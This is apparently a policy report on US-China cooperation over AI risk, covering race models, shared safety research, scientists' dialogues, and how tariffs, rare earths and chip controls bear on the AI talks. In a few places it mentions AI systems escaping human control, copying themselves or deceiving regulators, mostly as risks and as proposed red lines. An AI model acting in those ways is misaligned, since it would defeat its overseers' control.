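The model leaves out most of what diplomats could do, since teams choose their safety level once and cannot watch each other, make agreements or punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can respond to each other and find that openness instead helps restraint. They therefore suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to reveal new abilities sooner. They also find that faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, although it never rules out a race.

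### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from an assumption shared by supporters of an AI race, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that China might therefore attack an American project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also thought. Washington could avoid a serious risk of war only if Beijing did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or Beijing thought it could win the race itself. But if Beijing did not understand the stakes, Washington would have no rival to race. A project that needed huge data centres would be hard to hide. And if Beijing expected to win, the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

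Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers even if the project escaped attack. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power at home, which would make a coup much easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

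They conclude that each government would prefer to cooperate if it expected the other to do the same. Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a side that cooperates alone gets 2 and a side that races alone gets 0. The 2 and the 0 were probably swapped by mistake, since as written they make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does. With the two numbers switched, a government should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

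But another example in the same paper shows how easily the conclusion could change. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, and officials who trust their own engineers more than they trust Beijing may doubt that it could. The argument for cooperation also weakens if AI shifts military power only gradually, but so does the case for racing.

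### Why acting alone is not enough

A criminal who wants help with an attack can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strict rules in one country achieve little if the other country's models are freely available. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all Chinese models are open. They note that users can modify an open model without its developer's knowledge, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to keep its safeguards in place.

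The United States is also unlikely to keep advanced AI to itself. Brundage and Werner argue that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful models, partly because ten times as much computing power yields much less than ten times the performance.

Each developer also has too little reason to be careful, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as one of three parts of the problem, along with impatience and the contest to be first. A national law can make a company consider harm to its own country, but governments need an international rule to make them consider harm to each other's countries.

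Still, countries can do a lot alone. Brundage and Werner want Washington to pay for repairs to widely used open-source software, which would protect Chinese users too and requires no agreement. For some dangers, action by both governments would not be enough. Singer points out that security at biological laboratories has to improve worldwide.

So the second premise is too strong as a general claim. It fits military miscalculation best, because Washington alone cannot stop Beijing from misreading an American accident. For crime and terrorism, cooperation would add to national defences, and its value depends on how much danger remains despite those defences.

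### What rivals can safely share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. A safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about American weapons.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI. It identifies four dangers of working with a rival: the research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. It then considers how far each applies to four kinds of work, using reasoned judgement without experiments or scores.

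| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments steer the standard to their own advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | The rival uses it to build stronger models | Harder |
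| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | The tests reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | Harder |

The incident channel still lacks a common definition of an incident, which is one of the easier items. Evaluations are harder, partly because testers try to draw out everything a model can do. Telling earlier language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, so sharing a testing technique like that could also improve a rival's products. Singer would therefore let the governments discuss how to organise a team of testers, but not how testers get models to disclose sensitive data. Bucknall and colleagues also see little danger in joint work on whether tests are reliable.

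In a second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that both countries already recognise. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, standards and company papers, then sorted 430 passages by subject and graded the overlap between the two countries. The overlap was strong on making AI reliable and telling users how it works, moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and safety testing, and weak on privacy, legal liability and limits on computing power.

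These grades are a rough guide. Much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Similar wording doesn't show that either government would accept a shared rule. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models away from criminals, and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies.

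The third premise clearly does not hold for some measures. With access to Anthropic's Mythos model, Chinese banks could find and repair flaws in their software, but others in China could find flaws in American software. Anthropic has shared the model with about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

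Other cases are less clear because safety and capability often improve together. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them both better behaved and more useful. Siddiqui and colleagues found some of the strongest agreement on reliability, which every army also wants from its software. Most joint measures would strengthen the rival at least a little, so a better test is whether a measure prevents enough harm to justify the help it gives. A common definition of an incident does much better on that test than a shared computing centre.

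### Whether each side fears the same harms

The 2024 documents gave only limited support to the fourth premise. Siddiqui and colleagues found much more American than Chinese discussion of models that copy themselves or evade human control. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard, then removed the reference from a later one. A state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemical information, but it treated this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Such a test can detect forbidden answers without showing whether the chatbot would help someone build a weapon.

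Chinese researchers have since moved closer to the American view. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. The Fudan scholars write that no country can remain immune to AI risks. Xiao proposes that the two countries compare safety tests, agree on terms and rehearse incidents in which one side's system fails and the other misreads the failure.

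The laboratory tests and the *Qiushi* essay on loss of control are better evidence of real concern than articles in English. The official statements reveal less. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) records that in May 2026 the foreign ministry said only that the two countries should work together on AI's development and governance.

Scientists have agreed on much more detail than the governments have. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. This is Track II diplomacy, in which people discuss problems between governments without representing them. In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing the next year,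 they proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators. They discussed verification at a later meeting in Venice.

The people who attend these meetings already worry about AI and cannot commit their governments to anything. But they can give officials something to work from. The Beijing red lines, for example, could become the first entries on a list of incidents that each government must report.

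Beijing also has reasons to doubt that Washington would reciprocate. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Trump has sounded more worried at times, and Brundage and Werner quote his remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". Both governments have now shown some concern about misuse and loss of control, but neither has shown that it would give up much to prevent them.

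### An exchange of practice or a treaty

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, propose regular meetings in which technical officials would compare how they test models and work to reduce three risks: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The meetings would not be a negotiation, so neither side would adopt a safeguard in return for one from the other. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Both delegations would need technical experts as well as senior officials, to avoid the mismatch in Geneva.

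They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and treat the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the principle, but each had already decided to follow it for his own reasons.

This plan requires very little trust and would be hard for hawks in either country to attack. Its weakness is that under parallel action, each government takes only the steps it would take anyway. A government might conclude from the exchange that a danger is greater than it had thought, or learn a cheaper way to test a model. But the exchange could not produce a slowdown that each side would accept only if the other joined.

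MacCarthy and Schonander may also have been too cautious about what was politically possible. They thought Triolo's suggestion of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. Two months later, the governments agreed to set up the incident channel, though without the red lines.

Others want limits on development itself. Katzke and Futerman favour a treaty against building superintelligence, with each side able to check the other. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute replied that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plans to invest more than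 $53 billion. This is a strong objection only to a pause that doesn't also bind China.

A mutual pause would still be difficult because the country that is behind is harder to persuade, as Roussel and colleagues found with their model. A treaty would have to give that country some further reason to stop.

A third group would prepare for limits without adopting them yet. In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. The Brookings plan could help with that work, because governments that had compared tests for several years would find it easier to agree on which test results should stop a release.

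### When "win-win" hides a one-sided aim

Sceptics in both countries, such as McGuire and Global Times, suspect that talk of mutual benefit is a cover for other aims. The two Fudan articles give the American sceptics some support. One predicted that the AI dialogue would lean towards trade and export controls, and the other called chips the most practical test of both sides' sincerity. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to make China restrict its open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies.

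Even technical standards can favour one side. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations have used the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to promote standards that suit them and that China can then apply to foreign companies in its market. They consider such misuse the exception, but it gives negotiators a reason to read proposed standards closely.

A deal can be good for one side even if the other has a selfish motive, since both parties to a sale usually want to do well out of it. The test is whether the deal would still be worth having if the other government's motives were as bad as its critics believe. A warning about a runaway model passes, because it would help Washington protect its networks even if Beijing had joined the talks mainly to gain time. Trading chips for safety promises, which Singer rejects, fails because China would have the chips at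 once, while the United States would get nothing in return if the promises were insincere.

China can apply the same test to American proposals. A ban on open models would mostly affect Chinese companies, so Beijing would have good reason to suspect it, even if the danger from criminals is real. A requirement to test the most capable models, open or closed, before release would apply to companies in both countries, so it would be much harder to dismiss as a trick.

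## Tariffs, rare earths and chips: how trade disputes enter the AI talks

The same people negotiate AI and trade, which makes suspicion of hidden motives hard to avoid. When Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met in New York in September, they discussed both tariffs and the incident channel. Either government can hold up an AI agreement until it gets a trade concession, or offer a trade concession to make an AI agreement more attractive. Political scientists call this issue linkage.

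### How linkage makes and breaks deals

The classic economic account of linking issues in negotiations is Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett's *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Many agreements would help both sides but help one much more. Companies could even this out with a cash payment, but governments rarely pay each other openly. Tollison and Willett argued that governments can instead pair the agreement with a second one that helps the other side more.

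In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), James Sebenius, who had worked on the United Nations negotiations over the law of the sea, studied how adding or removing issues affects a negotiation. An extra issue can make a deal possible, but it can also prevent one that the sides would otherwise have reached, so negotiators sometimes do better by removing an issue.

A small example shows both effects. The numbers are again illustrative, and each is a gain or loss compared with no agreement.

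| Proposal | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing rule | +5 | −2 | China refuses |
| Tariff cut | −2 | +4 | The US refuses |
| Testing rule and tariff cut together | +3 | +2 | Both accept |
| Incident channel | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Sale of advanced chips | −5 | +3 | The US refuses |
| Incident channel and chips together | −3 | +5 | The US refuses |

Neither the testing rule nor the tariff cut can pass alone, but together they leave both countries better off. The incident channel can pass on its own because both countries want it. But if Beijing insists on getting chips along with it, Washington refuses the package and neither country gets the channel.

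Blocking the channel in this way lowers China's payoff by 2, or by less if Beijing counts part of an American loss as its own gain. If k, the weight on the rival's payoff in the earlier worked example, is 0.5, the loss falls to 1. Rivalry therefore reduces China's loss from obstruction and makes linked deals harder to reach. China values the testing-and-tariff package at 2 − 3k, so it would reject the package once k passed two thirds.

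A linked deal also depends on what each side can take back if the other cheats. Washington can restore a tariff, but it cannot recover chips from a data centre in Shanghai or testing methods it has already shared with Chinese officials. Tariff cuts are therefore a safer concession to trade for AI promises than chips are, and they may cost the United States little. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found American businesses and households bore about 90% of the economic burden of the 2025 tariffs.

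### From 145% to the Geneva truce

Trump put an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and another 10% in March, blaming China for the flow of fentanyl into the United States. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff of 34%, which he raised to 125% within a week as China retaliated. By then the new American tariffs on most Chinese goods totaled 145%, and China's on American goods totaled 125%. At those rates, much of the trade between the two countries was no longer worthwhile.

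Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng agreed to a truce in Geneva in May 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), each side lowered its tariffs by 115 percentage points and kept 10 points of its April tariff. The United States also kept its 20% fentanyl tariff. China suspended the other 24 points of its initial 34% tariff for 90 days and has renewed the suspension since.

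The table shows the tariffs that the US and China have each applied to most of the other's goods in Trump's second term. These are added to older duties, including US duties of roughly 25% from his first term.

| Date | American tariff | Chinese tariff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at the peak | 145% | 125% |
| May 2025, after Geneva | 30% | 10% |
| November 2025, after Busan | 20% | 10% |
| February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruling | 10% | 10% |
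| July 2026, forced-labour duties | 10% or 12.5% | 10% |
| Proposed in November 2026 | Up to 20%, or 40% if the truce fails | No change announced |

### Rare earths as China's leverage

China's strongest leverage in this dispute was its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into the powerful magnets used to turn electric motors and steer missiles. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets, though the metals themselves are not especially scarce. A new refinery takes years to build, so a foreign manufacturer that loses its Chinese supplier cannot quickly replace it.

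On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced the reciprocal tariff, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. At Geneva, China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April, but American officials soon complained that it was still issuing licences too slowly.

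China's own complaints were about AI. The day after the two sides announced the truce, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. Beijing said this undermined the truce. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Negotiators restored the truce in London in June, and by early July the United States had lifted the software restrictions in exchange for faster rare-earth licences.

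In the London deal, Washington traded away an export control within about six weeks of imposing it. This weakens the claim that American export controls are purely a matter of national security and never up for bargaining. Beijing learned that it could use rare earths to win changes in American technology policy, which tariffs had not achieved.

Washington extended its export restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to any firm at least half owned by them, a measure known as the affiliates rule. Soon afterwards, on 9 October, China announced controls that would apply even to goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It also said it would decide case by case whether to license exports of rare earths for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese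 goods.

### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi settled that confrontation in Busan on 30 October. The terms appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China agreed to:

- suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite;
- buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years;
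- drop its investigations of American chip companies.

The United States agreed to:

- halve the fentanyl tariff, to 10%;
- leave the higher reciprocal tariff suspended until 10 November 2026;
- suspend the affiliates rule for a year.

The White House described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. But China kept its licensing system and can tighten controls again by refusing to renew the licences. The truce gave each side a reason to wait, though both can still hurt each other.

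The United States also backed down on the affiliates rule, another export control, under pressure over rare earths. But Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had not discussed selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China.

### A new legal basis for the tariffs

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for the American half of this arrangement by ruling, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The 1977 law lets a president respond to foreign threats by regulating trade and freezing property. Trump had used it to impose the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs, which reached 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the president must show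 "clear congressional authorization" for such a broad power.

Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary 10% tariff on all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, or longer if Congress agrees. In May the US Court of International Trade ruled by two to one that this tariff was unlawful too, Almazora reports. In July the administration used Section 301 of the same act to put duties of 10% or 12.5% on 60 trading partners over forced labour.

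Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative act against unfair foreign practices after an investigation. Trump used it for his first-term tariffs on China, which the Supreme Court's ruling left in place. A Section 301 tariff takes longer to impose than one under an emergency order but is much more likely to survive in court.

On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China, unreasonably burden American trade through excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a duty of up to 20% on most Chinese goods, rising to 40% if the truce collapsed, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Added to the first-term tariffs, this would bring the total on a typical product to about 45%, or about 65% without the truce. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) explains that the forced-labour duty counts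 towards the 20% and that some goods would face a 10% duty or none. It adds that the 20% ceiling matches the rate from October 2025, so Washington is mainly trying to restore the tariffs the court removed.

When Beijing extended its side of the truce on 9 November, its tariff commission noted that Washington planned to replace the invalid tariffs and said it would adjust China's countermeasures "as appropriate". After the proposal, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called overcapacity "a false issue" but did not threaten retaliation.

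The rulings also changed which threats Washington can carry out quickly. In October 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff in a social media post and planned to impose it three weeks later. A similar tariff under Section 301 would now take months of investigation and hearings, and findings about factory capacity would be an awkward justification for punishing China over AI. Export controls are faster because the Commerce Department can impose them without first seeking public comment. The next sudden American move against China is therefore more likely to involve chips, the part of the trade dispute closest to the AI talks.

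### The Boards and the $30 billion

The two governments have tried to separate their easier trade disputes from the hard ones. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they created a Board of Trade to manage trade in goods that neither considers sensitive, and a Board of Investment to discuss investment disputes. The White House says China also agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028 (MLex, *White House says China agreed to Board of Trade*, 2026).

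China's commerce ministry announced on 16 May that the two countries would pursue reciprocal tariff cuts, but the White House fact sheet released the next day did not mention them, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). By September both governments had endorsed cuts on about $30 billion of goods each way. The tariff understanding became an agreement within months, even though only China's account had included it at first. That gives some hope for the military AI understanding from the Shenzhen meeting, which so far appears only in Bessent's account.

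The plan, called "30-for-30", covers American farm goods, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese small appliances, toys and decorations, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports that China's list has 1,619 tariff lines (categories of goods) and the American list has 77. More than 90% of the items on each list would be free of all the additional tariffs. Neither side promises to buy anything.

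The cuts would cover about 7% of US imports from China in 2024 and about a fifth of US exports to China. They matter more to American farmers than to Chinese industry. Farm goods make up more than half of the American exports on the list, and Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, argued in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the US and China should start with farm trade. He thought easy deals could build trust before the governments turned to AI and chips. Sebenius's work suggests this order has a drawback, because once Washington has traded a tariff cut for a Chinese one, it can no longer offer that cut in return for an AI rule.

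In September, Bessent spoke of seeing whether the two sides could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). A bigger deal would give them more room to exchange concessions on trade for concessions on AI, but a single unresolved dispute could then delay progress on more issues.

Chips are too sensitive for the Board of Trade, and Washington does not want to discuss them in the AI dialogue. Disagreements about chips therefore tend to go straight to Trump and Xi, who meet only a few times a year.

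### What is left for Miami

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Until then, China is suspending its 24% tariff, its restrictions on critical minerals, its measures against listed American companies, and its special port fees on American ships, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

Trump and Xi left both the truce and the $30 billion of tariff cuts for their meeting in Miami. They have some groundwork, since the Board of Trade met for the first time on 13 November, by video. Bessent has said that China is keeping its soybean promise but falling short on other farm purchases, which gives the Americans a complaint to bring. The dates that follow are close together:

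- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami.
- 5 January 2027: Comments close on the proposed American duties.
- 10 January: The truce expires.
- 25 January: The American hearing on the duties opens.
- Mid-February: New American chip restrictions take effect.

If the truce lapsed, China could bring back its mineral controls the same day, while the United States would have to wait at least two weeks for its 40% duty. American tariffs are also less popular than they were, and 62% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll after the midterms supported efforts to repeal them. China would be in a stronger position in a new trade dispute than it was in April 2025, which gives Washington good reason to extend the truce again.

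### The reversals over Nvidia's chips

American policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since early 2025. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it just weak enough to comply with limits Biden had tightened in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked it anyway by requiring a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration said it would allow sales, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return.

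By then Beijing had doubts about Nvidia's H20 chip. China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it.

In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for a 25% fee. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the fee as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing, which they must undergo in the United States before going on to China. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a national security law, so the Supreme Court's ruling on IEEPA did not affect it.

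The fee makes the sale a better deal for the United States only if the Chinese buyer pays it. In the earlier example, a chip sale was worth 1 to the United States and 2 to China, so Washington should refuse it if k was above 0.5. If Nvidia pays the fee out of its own profit, the money moves from an American company to the American government, and those values stay the same. If a higher price shifts 0.4 from China to the United States, the sale is worth 1.4 and 1.6, and Washington should accept it if k is below about 0.88. The chip is equally useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory in both cases.

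Few Chinese companies seem to want the H200. Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own, AsiaOne reported. By Lee's test of how many American chips Beijing lets its companies import, this suggests that the officials who want independence are ahead. But Chinese companies could also rent newer American chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which gave them less reason to buy an older model.

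Beijing's reluctance reduces what Washington can get for the H200, since China will not give up much on AI safety for a chip it hardly wants. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked for a trade deal to include access to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and China struggles to make. Access to this memory would help China replace American chips, so it would be a far more valuable concession than the H200 and a harder one for Washington to make.

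### New controls on both sides

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). American law had mainly controlled where chips were sent, so Chinese companies could rent American chips over the internet as long as the chips stayed outside China. The new rule takes effect 90 days after it was issued.

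A separate part of the controls covers transfers of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a local competitor would have to apply for a licence.

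The timing had more to do with a scandal at Nvidia than with the trade talks. Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive days earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre business that buys from Nvidia. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss spying allegations connected with the scandal.

It is also unclear who wrote the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts export controls. In Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If another part of the government wrote the rule, Chinese negotiators would find it even harder to know which American official could change it.

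China had moved first, on 16 October, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

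The Chinese draft is much milder than the American chip rules because it leaves alone most of the open models that foreigners already use. But it does give Beijing a new bargaining tool. If American companies come to depend on Chinese models or on Chinese engineers' methods, Beijing could delay their licences, as it did with rare earths. The draft could also help the talks a little, because it lists AI technologies that Beijing considers dangerous to export, and officials could compare that list with the American controls.

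### Whether chip controls belong in the AI talks

Most American participants in this debate, including McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander, want to keep chips out of the AI talks. Bessent similarly said of military AI that the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and would not be harmed by it.

Keeping chips off the agenda also protects the talks from new American chip restrictions. If chips were included, each new restriction would set back the AI dialogue, and Chinese officials would have to respond there. In the earlier example, the incident channel survived only as long as nobody tied it to chips.

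One argument for including chips in the AI talks is that Beijing cares more about them than about anything Washington has offered so far. The Geneva talks of 2024 stalled when the American delegation could not discuss them. If the agenda covers only American priorities, China has little reason to make concessions, even if it has a reason to attend. The deals over design software and the affiliates rule also make it hard to claim that export controls are not negotiable.

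Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, so a binding limit on such models would probably be partly a limit on computing power. The two governments could not negotiate that without discussing who has the chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is behind needs more persuading to accept a pause. Access to computing power is the obvious way to persuade China.

Rented computing might offer a compromise. Washington could license Chinese companies to rent American chips in data centres abroad if they tested their models for dangerous abilities before release. The November rule already requires licences, so the Commerce Department could attach such a condition. Washington could cut off a company that stopped testing, whereas it could not take back chips already sold, but the company would keep every model it had already trained. Beijing would also dislike a system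 that let Americans see how much computing its companies used and switch it off.

Whether to include chips in the AI talks should depend on the rule being negotiated. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods is worth having without a deal on chips, and adding chips to the negotiation would put it at risk. A limit on what developers may build would require China to stop while it was behind, and Beijing seems unlikely to accept that without more computing power in return.

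### Whether trade shocks have stopped the AI talks

The record since early 2025 only partly supports the idea that trade conflict makes shared AI rules impossible. If that idea were right, the talks would have stopped or slowed after the worst trade shocks.

| Date | Trade shock | AI talks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tariffs reach 145%, China restricts rare earths, the US blocks the H20 | None under way |
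| May 2025 | Disputes over Huawei chips and design software | None under way |
| October 2025 | China's broad rare-earth controls and Trump's 100% tariff threat | None under way, but Xi raised AI in Busan three weeks later |
| July 2026 | American forced-labour duties | Went on, with a first session in September |
| October 2026 | China's draft controls on AI technology | Preparations went on |
| 16 November 2026 | American restrictions on chips and remote access | The leaders met three days later; the November session is unconfirmed |
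| 25 November 2026 | Proposed American duties of 20% or 40% | Too early to tell |

No trade shock in 2026 visibly ended the talks. The November chip rule was the hardest test because it targeted what China cares about most, just before a summit there. Xi still received Trump at the airport, and by Bessent's account the two agreed on human involvement in military AI. The AI session due that month may have been delayed, but no public evidence links a delay to the chip rule.

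The gap in 2025 is harder to interpret. No AI talks were under way for the trade war to interrupt, though it may be one reason none began. But the new administration had also shown little interest in AI safety, and might not have held talks even without a trade war. AI returned to the agenda at the same meeting that produced the truce, which suggests the trade war may have played a part.

An older case also suggests that tariffs alone do not stop these talks. On 14 May 2024, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100% and announced higher ones on chips, but American and Chinese officials still met in Geneva that day to discuss AI. They never held a second round, though the disagreement over chip access explains that better than the car tariff does.

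Beijing suspended maritime and climate talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024 over Taiwan, so an American arms package for the island probably threatens the AI dialogue more than a 20% tariff does.

All of this evidence comes from talks that required little of either government. A government can attend a meeting and denounce a tariff in the same week because attending commits it to almost nothing. Asking China to hold back a new model while American rules limit its access to chips would be a larger demand, and neither government has yet tried to negotiate anything like that during a trade dispute.

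The shocks of 2026 were also fairly mild. The proposed American duty stays within the ceiling set at Busan as long as the truce holds, and China has answered with objections instead of new mineral controls. Officials on both sides seem to be limiting trade disputes partly to protect the summits, and the AI talks benefit from that restraint. Much of that restraint would disappear if the truce lapsed on 10 January. If American and Chinese technical staff kept meeting about AI while the 24% tariff and the rare-earth controls came back, that would be much stronger evidence that the talks can survive a trade war.

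## What the US-China climate talks show

The AI talks are too new to show whether they could survive a serious crisis between the two governments. Climate talks have a much longer record, but people draw opposite lessons from it. A 2021 commentary in The Japan Times called climate change the "ultimate test" of whether rivals can cooperate, and concluded that if the United States and China failed at it, "they cannot work together anywhere". An article in Just Security, a legal forum, treats climate as the prime example of the world's failure to solve shared problems, and argues that the same failure now holds back rules on AI. Neither view quite fits 2026, when the two governments are holding official talks on AI but, as far as the public record shows, none on climate.

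### The road to Paris

For years the two governments disagreed about who should cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries but none for China, which was then much poorer. According to Tech Policy Press, American politicians objected that limiting emissions in the United States but not China would help Chinese industry. The United States never ratified the protocol.

Barack Obama and Xi found a way around this dispute in Beijing on 12 November 2014. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), each country set its own target. According to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the United States would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, when about 20% of its energy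 would come from non-fossil sources. The targets did not depend on each other, and there was no penalty for missing them.

This closely resembles the parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for AI. But officials had negotiated privately for months, and each president gained from appearing beside the other. Obama could answer the complaint that China was doing nothing, and Xi could present China as a responsible power.

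The two sides also agreed on wording that other countries could accept. They kept the UN principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which China valued, and added "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed expectations of China to rise as it grew richer. The Paris Agreement used the same words a year later. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called the two countries' leadership a major contributor to the agreement. The White House was praising its own work, but the shared wording supports the claim.

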